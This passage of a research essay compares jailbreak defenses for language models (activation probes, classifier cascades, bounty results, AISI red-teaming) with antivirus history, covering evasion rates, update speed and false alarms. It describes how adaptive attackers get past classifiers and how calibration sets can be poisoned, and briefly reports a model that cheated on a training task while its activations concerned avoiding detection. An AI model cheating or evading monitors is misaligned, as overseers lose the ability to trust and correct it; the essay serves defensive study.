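| Middle | −3 | 3.05 | 0.2% |
| Harmful passage | 3 | 0.05 | 99.7% |

With equal weights, the total penalty would be 2.37, almost all of it for scoring the opening and the middle as harmless. Softmax weights reduce it to 0.06, so training does little to change those scores. If the same three scores came from a harmless exchange, the high one would be a false alarm but would still get 99.7 percent of the weight, and the penalty would be 3.04, up from 1.04 with equal weights. The larger penalty makes sense because one flag is enough to stop an answer.

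The full system is a cascade. The probe reads every exchange as the model writes, and passes anything above a threshold to a larger classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Then the system combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

When Anthropic ran the cascade in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5 percent of it to the larger classifier, and the system would have refused only about one exchange in 2,000. The threshold for passing exchanges on can be low because passing one on doesn't mean refusing it. Antivirus products also send only some files to the stages that need more computation. In both systems, a mistake at the first stage can be final because later stages don't check what the first stage has scored as safe.

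A second detector helps most when it catches what the first one misses. If two detectors each miss 10 percent of attacks and their errors are independent, both miss only 1 percent of attacks, compared with 10 percent if they always make the same errors. Cunningham and colleagues compared how detectors ranked the stored jailbreaks. The probe agreed less with a text classifier than two text classifiers agreed with each other, even though all three were trained on the same kind of data. They conclude that the probe makes more independent errors. Combining the probe with a classifier also worked better than a pair of text classifiers that used more compute.

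The size of that advantage is a little uncertain, because the researchers chose the best weighting for each pair using the same exchanges they tested it on. Equal weights did almost as well, so this probably matters little for the probe. A more important limit is that the test used jailbreaks that were already written. An attacker who tries to fool both detectors at once might find inputs that both miss.

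### The written rules are still a list

The probe depends on a list of forbidden words or concepts, although it doesn't contain one. People write the list as a set of rules, a language model turns the rules into examples, and a text classifier trained on such examples gives each exchange a score for the probe to learn from. If the rules cover only weapons, none of these steps teaches the probe to recognize fraud, though it may still react to some harms outside the rules.

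Latent Guard's list of concepts had the same coverage problem. Adding a rule here requires new examples and more training, while Latent Guard's operator only has to add an entry to the list. But a written rule can separate vaccine research from weapons, while the concept "virus" covers both. Whether the probe learns that distinction depends on the examples. Cunningham and colleagues found that it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did, perhaps because it had partly learned to recognize the subject.

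JBShield needs sample jailbreaks as well as harmful prompts, while MTK needs no jailbreaks and trains its last stage only on harmless prompts. MTK's approach is close to the old proposal by Ranum, and by Song and colleagues, to describe what is normal and flag the rest. But MTK's 800 harmful references still affect what counts as normal, and a harmless prompt unlike anything in the bank may look suspicious.

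Detectors can also be built without labeled examples. Shone and Dunlap chose individual neurons, the units that make up a network's layers, using the passages that activated them most and automatic descriptions of what they respond to. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples. Someone still has to say which kind of harm to look for before choosing a neuron.

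### Putting activations into words

A tool that described a model's activations in ordinary language could in principle mention a danger that nobody had listed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents such a tool, built from two copies of a language model. The first copy turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to preserve much of what the activation encodes.

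In pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions of its activations sometimes indicated that the model believed it was being tested, although it had not said so. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* also reports that when Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the text derived from its activations was about how to avoid detection. Neither idea required training a separate probe.

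The descriptions may be inaccurate, because training rewards the reconstruction and not the truth of the text. A monitor that reads them also needs a way to decide which ones are alarming, such as a written policy or another language model's judgment, so some of the coverage problem would remain.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of its models, has shifted toward safety work that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text may reveal less. Much of this work concerns misbehavior by the models rather than forbidden requests from users. Anthropic already runs production monitors built on tools that turn internal activity into text, but the team says these tools are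 not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

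## How often do determined attackers get past concept-level defenses?

Almost all individual attempts against the best concept-level defenses fail, but skilled attackers who keep trying for hours or days have usually succeeded. The published figures can seem to conflict because they measure different things.

### Three measures of evasion

Suppose a company tests a door lock against 100 known lockpicking tools and two of them work, so the lock fails against 2 percent of a fixed set. The company then invites locksmiths to try whatever they like. One of their 5,000 attempts succeeds, a rate of 0.2 per thousand. The locksmith who got in had worked for 30 hours, which is the time to first success.

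All three numbers describe the same lock, but nobody could calculate one from another. The share of a fixed set of tools that open the lock depends on who chose the tools. If the company designed the lock with those 100 tools in mind, the 2 percent figure is a poor guide to how well the lock will resist a new tool.

The success rate per thousand attempts depends on how attackers use their attempts. If a program sends 100,000 slightly different prompts before one works, the rate is only 0.01 per thousand, even though the attack fully succeeded. The time to the first success depends on the attackers' skill and access, and on whether testers count only the successful attacker's hours or everyone's. That time also matters only for the first attack, because other people can reuse a published jailbreak within minutes.

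Some tests count any harmful answer as a successful attack, while others count only a universal jailbreak, which is a single strategy that works on most harmful requests in a domain.

### The 2025 classifiers

Anthropic tested the 2025 version of the Constitutional Classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86 percent of the time without the classifiers and 4.4 percent of the time with them, so the classifiers missed roughly one in 20 of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

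Anthropic also offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get an earlier prototype to give detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. Over two months, 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, and a low evasion rate is easier to achieve when a system refuses that much.

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public spend a week trying to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline case. The 339 people who got past at least one question together spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Attackers defeated the defense within a week, even though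 they found only about one universal jailbreak per 300,000 chats.

Anthropic pointed out two ways the public test was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test a recipe by following it. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week. Normally it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and fixed the weaknesses those users found.

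### Twenty-one vulnerabilities in 1.7 million queries

Cunningham and colleagues ran similar bounty programs on four systems: their version of the 2025 classifiers, the exchange classifier that reads each answer together with its prompt, a two-stage cascade of such classifiers, and the final system with the activation probe. Participants tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if, on at least six questions, its answers scored at least half as high for detail as an unprotected model's.

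The rates are so low that this table gives them per million queries:

| System | Guarded model | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 |
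| Final system with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 |

The intervals in the last column come from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. For a count of n, the interval runs from L to U, where an average of L would produce n or more events only 2.5 percent of the time, and an average of U would produce n or fewer only 2.5 percent of the time. For the final system n is 1, so

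1 − e^(−L) = 0.025, which gives L = 0.025

e^(−U)(1 + U) = 0.025, which gives U = 5.57

Dividing both by 198,000 queries gives 0.1 and 28.1 per million.

The final system's measured rate is about a quarter of the previous generation's, but their intervals overlap over most of their length. That overlap alone doesn't rule out a real difference. The final system received 22 percent of the two systems' combined queries and had one of their 14 vulnerabilities. If both had the same true rate, the final system would have one or none of the 14 about 15 percent of the time. The improvement may well be real, but there is too little data to establish it.

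There is somewhat better evidence that reading the answer together with the prompt helps. The three newer systems all do this, and they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries combined. If they were no better than the previous generation, a result at least this good would occur about 4.5 percent of the time. The final system refused 0.050 percent of production traffic, compared with 0.073 percent for the previous generation, so the improvement didn't come from refusing more requests.

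All these calculations understate the uncertainty, because the vulnerabilities were probably not independent. One skilled participant can find several related ones. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the program for the cascade and the final system, replacing four of the eight questions, raising the top bounty to $35,000 and shifting the rewards toward jailbreaks that worked on more questions. They gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria, which probably made success easier. They also stopped charging queries against a limited credit, which may have encouraged more queries and so lowered the rate. The guarded models differed too, although the researchers believe that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

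A stricter measure counts only jailbreaks that got answers to all eight questions. Participants found four against the previous generation, after an average of 27 hours by their own estimates, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none against the cascade or the final system. Participants spent about 1,736 hours in total on the final system, and the person who found the only high-risk vulnerability had spent 30 hours.

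However, expert red-teamers outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. The program's count of zero for the cascade therefore depended on its participants and their tools as well as on the defense. The same could be true of the count of zero for the final system.

### What evasion costs the attacker

Getting past a classifier is of little use to an attacker if the model then answers wrongly. The two evasions that Cunningham and colleagues tried on Claude Opus 4 cut its score on difficult science questions from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent and 49 percent, respectively. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would score 25 percent. The first evasion left the model with only about 15 percent of its advantage over guessing, (32.3 − 25)/(74.2 − 25), and the second left about half.

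This loss, which researchers call the jailbreak tax, shrinks as models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured it for 28 jailbreaks on five sets of harmless science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1 percent of its normal score. Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model, lost 7.7 percent when allowed to reason for as long as possible. More capable models are better at decoding disguised questions, which leaves them more capacity to answer.

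The researchers also tested the jailbreaks against Anthropic's deployed biology classifier, using 25 harmful prompts on each of three models. Most jailbreaks almost never got through. The strongest, which an automated search had produced by testing prompts against the classifiers, got through 92 to 100 percent of the time and reduced the models' ability by less than 5 percent. Prompts that fooled the classifier more thoroughly did not reduce ability more.

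This is the clearest test of the third prediction from the antivirus record, that attackers who can query a defense will evade it far more often than a fixed collection of attacks does. Only the attack changed, while the classifier and the harmful requests stayed the same. An average across attacks can hide such a difference. If 27 jailbreaks always failed and one always worked, a test that used each jailbreak equally often would give an evasion rate of 3.6 percent, close to the 4.4 percent for the 2025 classifiers.

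Jailbreaks may still reduce performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary experiment on a task with many steps, some of the jailbreaks reduced Opus 4.6's performance by an average of 40 percent. Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models and assumed that jailbreaks reduce performance equally on harmful and harmless questions. They advise developers not to count on the performance loss when arguing that a model is safe.

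Malware authors have rarely faced a comparable tradeoff. Disguise can make a program larger and slower, but a processor carries out disguised instructions as accurately as plain ones, so a password stealer that still works after being disguised steals the same passwords.

The closest equivalent in malware is probably ransomware that encrypts files slowly to avoid a behavior monitor, which gives the victim more time to stop it. As with a jailbreak, evading the detector makes the attack less effective. Better models reduce this problem for jailbreakers, but faster computers don't remove it for ransomware authors.

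### Hours of expert work

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has experts attack companies' safeguards. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. But the time they needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) says it rose from ten minutes to seven hours.

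Davies also reports that jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours to find, while those for other harmful content took ten minutes. The times differ because developers have concentrated their safeguards on a few severe dangers. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. Capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance, and Davies attributes the improvements to engineering work on safeguards.

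Results from 2026 are similar for cyberattacks. AISI developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to the technology news site The Decoder. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final version.

Adaptive attackers have defeated many defenses that had good published scores. Monitors that read a model's internal activations are not exempt.

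OpenAI added such monitors to GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. According to the model's system card, a report on its safety tests, the whole monitoring system caught 94.8 percent of difficult harmful examples in biology and 80.6 percent in cybersecurity. AISI still found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

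AISI's testers could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and they saw the classifiers' verdicts immediately. Ordinary attackers would not get this help, so the hours the testers needed are a low estimate for an outsider of equal skill. The results apply to the safeguards as a whole, so they don't show how often the activation monitors would fail on their own.

OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for jailbreaks. With the safeguards switched on, the best jailbreak it found let the model solve 10 percent of the tasks in a cybersecurity test. After OpenAI changed the safeguards, the same jailbreak let it solve none. That result covers only one known attack, like an antivirus company's test of a scanner on a virus whose signature it has just added.

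### When a test finds nothing

GPT-5.6 Sol did much better in a test where the attacks did not change in response to the model's answers. For that test, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) combined publicly known jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-assembled ones. It counted an attack as universal if the attack succeeded more than 75 percent of the time in at least one of five domains, which covered weapons and cyberattacks.

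| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | No jailbreak found |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | No jailbreak found |

The differences matter because an attacker stopped by one company can go to another. But for GPT-5.6 Sol, the zeros are compatible with AISI's successes, because AISI's experts could study the safeguards and adjust their attacks, while Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adapt in this way.

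Even if attackers don't adapt, a defense that blocks all 1,000 random attacks in a test could still let through up to about 0.3 percent of attacks. Timm and colleagues estimate that their techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3 percent of 100 million is 300,000 working jailbreaks. The true number may be far smaller, or zero.

In June 2026, the US government barred non-citizens from using Claude Fable 5, reportedly because Amazon had found a jailbreak that let the model search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone and announced its return on June 30 with a new system for detecting jailbreaks, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Timm and colleagues ran their test about two weeks later, so their result doesn't apply to the safeguards that Amazon got past.

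The choice of test prompts can also exaggerate progress between models. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 94 percent of high-risk biology jailbreaks and 41 percent of cybersecurity jailbreaks, while GPT-6 Astra fails on 2.7 percent (95% interval 1.3 to 4.4) and 8.5 percent (5.6 to 11.6). OpenAI had generated the prompts by attacking earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. It also switched off the classifiers and other production safeguards, so the test measures the model's own refusals.

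Four private companies tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. But OpenAI's own testers found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop cyberattacks, and the company took steps to block them. The system card's section on jailbreaks doesn't list AISI among the outside testers, so the card offers no direct comparison with AISI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

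The biosecurity organization SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol with a fixed set of requests. OpenAI reports that Astra failed to refuse 17 percent of the requests it should have refused, compared with 34 percent for Sol. But Astra also refused almost 5 percent of harmless requests, up from 1 percent for Sol, so some of the apparent gain may come from a stricter threshold.

Test results can depend heavily on which safeguards are active, as a newer model shows. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions of the model, which OpenAI released in November. In a test about evading biological screening, every version with full production safeguards refused all the requests, while an early version without the biology classifiers rarely refused them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all even with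 the classifiers off. The test used fixed requests, so it doesn't measure how long a determined attacker would need to get past the safeguards.

### Which antivirus rates are comparable?

The miss rates from antivirus and classifier tests aren't directly comparable, because the tests used different kinds of attacks. The 2025 classifiers missed 4.4 percent of automated jailbreaks, about 20 times the rate at which the average product missed malicious files (0.21 percent) in the 2026 test of 20 consumer antivirus products. But the malware was in general circulation, and the antivirus companies had had about a month to add it to their lists. Anthropic's test prompts included some of the most effective jailbreaks known and some designed to get past classifiers.

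Frozen antivirus tests come a little closer to measuring how often determined attackers succeed. The median product in these tests missed 16 percent of new malware in 2014 and 19 percent in 2015. But these rates are a better guide to how a defense handles new material than to how it handles a determined attacker.

The fairest comparison is between attacks that someone designed to get past a particular learned detector:

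| Defense | What the attacker had | Share of attacks that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus, 2019 | A product to study and one general change to the files | 50% in the company's tests, about 85% in outside reports |
| Android malware classifier in *REPLICANT*, with retraining only | Full knowledge of the classifier | 98% |
| Anthropic's deployed biology classifier, tested by Zhu and colleagues | An automated search that could query the classifiers | 92–100% |

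In all three cases, the attacker had adapted to the defense before the final measurement. Attackers' success rates are high in both fields, so detecting concepts instead of malicious files has not made learned detectors immune to adaptive attacks. The table can't be used to rank the defenses, because the attackers had different amounts of knowledge and the tests used different false positive rates. The combined method in *REPLICANT* did far better, but only against attackers who had stopped adapting.

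These antivirus tests count files, so they have no equivalent of rates per million queries or hours of red-teaming. Malware authors can test on their own copy of a scanner, where nobody records their failures. A company that hosts an AI model or runs a cloud scanner can count attempts and ban accounts, so a low success rate per attempt offers more protection than it does when attackers have their own copy.

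The harm from a single miss also differs between the two fields. A malicious file that gets past a scanner can infect the machines it reaches, while attackers can use a universal jailbreak to get answers to many different harmful questions until the company blocks it. A miss rate of one in a thousand therefore means a different level of safety in each field, even when testers count misses the same way.

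## How fast must defenders update?

Defenders have to fix a weakness before many attackers use it, so the deadline depends on how quickly an attack spreads and how much harm each successful attack does. Antivirus companies learned to deliver updates within minutes, but they often took weeks or months to notice what needed fixing. Developers of generative models can also update some defenses quickly once somebody notices the attack.

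### From bulletin boards to the cloud

In 1993, users of Microsoft's scanner had to install new virus definitions by hand. By 2014, according to AV-Comparatives, most antivirus products had daily, hourly or cloud updates. A cloud-connected scanner can check an unfamiliar file against the company's servers, so a new entry there protects every connected customer at once.

Fast delivery doesn't help until the company has an update to deliver. Weeks after the 2014 frozen test, some cloud-dependent products still failed to detect malware from it.

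AV-Comparatives' *Vendors’ reaction to undetected malware samples* followed up an earlier test, probably from September 2015, in which the products had an internet connection. The testers had sent each company the malicious files that its product missed. A hundred days later, many companies had added detection for all of them, but six had added only about 90 percent. Those six products now detected 99.2 to 99.9 percent of the test files, so they must originally have missed roughly 1 to 8 percent. A well-known company outside the test also added about 90 percent of its misses in that time without receiving any files, so receiving them seems to have made little difference to the six slower companies.

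### Attacks that ran for months

A zero-day attack exploits a software flaw that nobody has publicly disclosed. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) used Symantec's records from 11 million computers to measure how long such attacks last. They started with flaws that had since become public, identified malicious files that exploited them, and looked up when each file first appeared on a customer's machine.

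"Before We Knew It: An Empirical Study of Zero-Day Attacks in the Real ..." found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks ran for 19 days to 30 months before disclosure, with a median of 8 months and an average of 312 days. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

These periods end on the date the flaw became public, which isn't necessarily when antivirus products first detected the attack. Heuristics or behavior monitors may have stopped some of the files earlier. But the study could include only attacks that somebody eventually discovered. Most of these attacks hit few computers, which probably helped them stay hidden.

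### The update that crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors customers' computers for signs of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024), Falcon's detection rules are updated several times a day. These rules are behavioral heuristics, so moving from signatures to behavioral detection did not remove the need for frequent updates.

At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike released rules to detect malicious use of named pipes, a Windows feature that programs use to exchange data. Computers that received the rules began to crash, and CrowdStrike corrected the rules 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows devices. That is about 109,000 devices for every minute the faulty rules were available.

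According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the new rules were written for 21 pieces of data, but Falcon supplied only 20. Earlier rules of this type had a wildcard in the last position, so Falcon never had to read the missing item. One of the new rules required a specific value there, so Falcon tried to read past the end of the list in memory, and Windows crashed.

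CrowdStrike had tested this type of rule, but all 12 automated test cases also had a wildcard in the last position. A separate program that checked new rules was written on the assumption that Falcon would supply all 21 items. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that CrowdStrike had not put such rule updates through the same tests and reviews as its software updates.

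Afterwards, CrowdStrike began to test every position with a specific value and to release new rules in stages. A small group of computers now gets each rule first, and the company checks for crashes or a jump in false alarms before sending it to larger groups. Customers can also choose when and where to install the rules. If CrowdStrike had sent the July update to 1 percent of the affected devices and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But with staged release, the last group waits longer for protection.

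### Four ways to update a generative model

A company that hosts its own model can update a safeguard for all its users by changing one system. Its options differ greatly in speed and in how much they can fix:

- Adding an entry to a list takes the least work. An operator of Latent Guard can add a concept without retraining the filter. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that searches for new jailbreaks at a chosen interval, such as weekly or monthly, and adds them to its stored examples. An entry helps only against requests that resemble it.

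- Retraining a probe or classifier takes between about a day and several weeks, depending on how much testing the company does before release. It can cover many variants of an attack, or a whole new category of harm.

- Retraining the model itself can improve its refusals even where no separate filter is running, but this is slow and expensive. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, write that the safety training of deployed models is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks.

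- Recalling released weights is impossible. A company can switch off a model it hosts, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026, according to 0DIN's *one jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*. It can't switch off copies that people have downloaded, and releasing a safer version doesn't change the old ones.

Updating the model can also disrupt an unmodified probe, because the probe depends on the model's activations. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with an updated version. In the worst of 18 cases, the false positive rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent. In another case, the probe became much more permissive.

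The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a common check, would not have revealed the problem. It depends only on how a detector ranks prompts, and it changed by no more than 0.0058 in any case. Suppose the threshold is 3.7 and an update adds 1 to every score. The ranking stays the same, but a harmless prompt that used to score 3 now scores 4, and the probe flags it.

For a simple repair, the developer runs a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and moves the threshold so that the probe again flags 1 percent of them. This requires no new labels, but the prompts must be trustworthy. If an attacker replaces 1 percent of the set with harmful prompts that score very high, those prompts fill the 1 percent that the probe is allowed to flag, and the threshold moves up to their level. In Shire and Kim's tests, the probe then caught at most 1.7 percent of harmful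 prompts.

### A frozen test for jailbreak detectors

The second prediction from the antivirus record was that concept-level defenses will get worse if developers stop updating them. Piet and colleagues ran the closest equivalent to a frozen antivirus test. They collected about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month's data. Over the next nine months, the frozen detector's evasion rate rose from 0.2 to 5.5 percent.

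They also retrained the detector every week, using either human labels or its own. To produce its own labels, the current detector classified the week's prompts, and the researchers trained the next version as if those verdicts were correct. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught at a fixed false positive rate (FPR):

| Training | Whole detector, 0.1% FPR | Whole detector, 1% FPR | Small classifier on a frozen model, 1% FPR |
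|---|---|---|---|
| First month only | 95.8% | 98.0% | 96.4% |
| Weekly, human labels | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Weekly, own labels | 99.7% | 99.8% | 95.6% |

Training the whole detector on its own labels worked as well as training it on human labels. The jailbreaks changed slowly enough that each version of the detector caught most of the next week's. In the last month of data, retraining monthly worked as well as retraining weekly.

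The last column is the most relevant to activation probes because it covers a small classifier trained on top of an unchanged language model. This classifier did best of all with human labels, but with its own labels it did slightly worse than without any retraining. Developers who want to keep a probe up to date may therefore have to pay people to label examples.

The decline supports the prediction, though it was much smaller than the one for DREBIN, which missed about half of the malware in its two-year frozen test. Not all malware classifiers degrade that much. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a frozen classifier caught 96.2 percent of malware in the last two months of a 14-month dataset, compared with 99.5 percent for one retrained monthly. That difference is close to the one Piet and colleagues found for jailbreaks.

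Their test was also fairly easy. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from just 76 texts on one website. The researchers sampled these texts repeatedly according to their popularity and combined them with different harmful questions, so the frozen detector was tested on many repeats. They also assumed that attackers did not adapt to the detector.

The retrained detector did much worse on kinds of attack that weren't in its training data, catching only 14 percent of successful GCG attacks and 10 percent of successful AutoDAN attacks. Retraining it on its own labels couldn't correct this, because it would label most of these attacks as harmless and then be trained on those mistakes.

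To find such attacks, Piet and colleagues developed a second method, active monitoring. When a prompt gets a harmful answer, the system tries ten other harmful questions in place of the original one. If the answers include at least five different types of harm, the rest of the prompt is probably a universal jailbreak. This caught 79 percent of the successful GCG attacks and 51 percent of the successful AutoDAN attacks. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) instead monitors a model's representations for signs that incoming attacks have changed enough to call for an update.

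### Signatures for jailbreaks

A developer may be able to learn a good deal from a single example of a new jailbreak. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response* with six attack strategies and the models of the time, such as GPT-4o. For each strategy, they took one successful jailbreak and had a language model write 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful topics. They then fine-tuned a classifier on the imitations.

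This cut the success rate of the same strategies by a factor of more than 240, and that of modified versions, such as Morse code instead of a simpler cipher, by a factor of more than 15. Training with all the imitations, rather than only the original examples, lowered the average success rate across both kinds of attack from about 12 percent to about 1.3 percent.

Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text patterns to match the jailbreaks, much like antivirus signatures. The patterns worked well on the original strategies but lost more effectiveness on the modified versions than the classifier did.

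Text patterns can still be useful while defenders prepare something better. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco, a networking and security company, uses them. Every night, Cisco's software collects reports of new attacks from research papers and security websites and scores them by priority. Analysts review the most urgent ones. If an attack has recognizable wording, they write a rule for it in YARA, a tool designed to identify malware.

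Cisco checks each rule for false alarms against a large collection of stored prompts, then releases it gradually and keeps earlier versions in case it needs to revert. Swanda and colleagues cite the CrowdStrike outage as an example of what can go wrong. A new classifier takes days to weeks, and the rule provides some protection in the meantime. Attackers can get around the rule by rewording the jailbreak, but it blocks people who copy the original text. Swanda and colleagues don't report how many attacks the rules stop or how many hours each rule takes to release.

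In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) report how long it takes to update a classifier that the security company Sangfor has in production. Staff first spend about two hours confirming a new threat and preparing at least 30 examples. AI agents then generate training data in about five hours and check it in three, and retraining takes six. The total is 16 hours, or 24 if the classifier needs a further stage of training. Sangfor's staff used to spend 40 to 90 hours of work on each threat.

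From April to June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language for which the AI agents could not produce good training data. The company still requires a person to confirm each threat, partly to make it harder for attackers to insert misleading examples into the training data.

Some of these threats were new forms of familiar requests, and others were kinds of harm the classifier had never been trained to recognize. Three updates for other threats did little to fill the gap in its coverage of gambling requests, raising its F1 score on them from 0.52 to 0.60. The fourth update, which was about gambling, raised the score to 0.99.

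Automatic updates can also miss a gap in coverage. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) presents a classifier that looks for unusual prompts and learns from them. In the paper's tests, the classifier adapted to new jailbreaks in a median of two training steps. When Ming and colleagues tried it on two new categories of misinformation, it didn't adapt, because the prompts looked like ordinary text.

### When speed matters more than accuracy

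A simple formula helps to compare faster updates with better detection:

harmful answers = attempts per day × success rate × days until the fix

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a day, 2 percent succeed, and the developer takes ten days to fix the weakness. The attackers get 1,000 × 0.02 × 10 = 200 harmful answers. Halving either the success rate or the delay reduces this to 100.

This changes if the number of attempts rises or falls over the ten days:

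| Attempts | No improvement | Half the success rate | Half the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 every day | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 on the first day, doubling daily | 205 | 102 | 6 |
| 5,000 on the first day, halving daily | 200 | 100 | 194 |

Halving the delay is better whenever more than half of the attempts would come in the second half of the period. This is likely when news of a jailbreak is spreading. The surge in attacks that Bilge and Dumitras found after disclosure is an extreme example. If most attackers try immediately and then lose interest, a fix halfway through the period comes too late to help much, so lowering the success rate is better.

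The delay includes the time before anyone notices the attack. Suppose a jailbreak succeeds five times an hour. With Sangfor's old process, which took 40 to 90 hours, attackers would get 200 to 450 harmful answers. With the new process, they would get 80 to 120. If nobody noticed the jailbreak for the first ten days, attackers would get another 1,200 answers. The totals would then be 1,400 to 1,650 with the old process and 1,280 to 1,320 with the new one, so the faster fix would prevent a much smaller share of the harmful answers.

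The formula also adds up harmful answers as if they were all equally bad. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may not be enough when a single answer could cause great harm. If attackers get an average of three such answers before the fix, and successes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻³, or 95 percent. Halving the average, through a faster fix or a lower success rate, still leaves a 78 percent chance.

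## What do false alarms cost, and who pays?

When almost all traffic is harmless, most flags from even a very accurate detector are false alarms. A false alarm may delay one user by a few seconds or shut down thousands of computers. False alarms from concept-level defenses mainly hinder people whose ordinary work is close to a forbidden subject, such as biologists and security engineers.

### Why most flags are wrong

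Suppose an AI company handles a million exchanges, ten of them harmful, and its detector catches all ten. With a false positive rate of 0.05 percent, the detector also flags about 500 harmless exchanges, so only 10 of its 510 flags, or about 2 percent, are correct. With a rate of 0.38 percent, it flags about 3,800 harmless exchanges, and only about 0.3 percent of its flags are correct.

If b is the base rate, m the evasion rate and f the false positive rate, then

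share of flags that are right = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

The result depends heavily on b. This table uses the same detector throughout, with no misses and a false positive rate of 0.05 percent:

| Base rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2, as in many laboratory tests | 99.95% |
| 1 in 100 | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000, as in the example | 2% |

Half the prompts in the tests of Latent Guard and JBShield were harmless, so their accuracy figures are a poor guide to what share of their flags would be correct in real use.

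Stefan Axelsson made this argument about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a system that checks a million log entries a day, of which 20 come from break-ins. Even if the system catches all 20, a third of its alarms will be false if it wrongly flags just one harmless entry in 100,000. He concluded that false alarms, more than missed attacks, limit how useful such a system can be.

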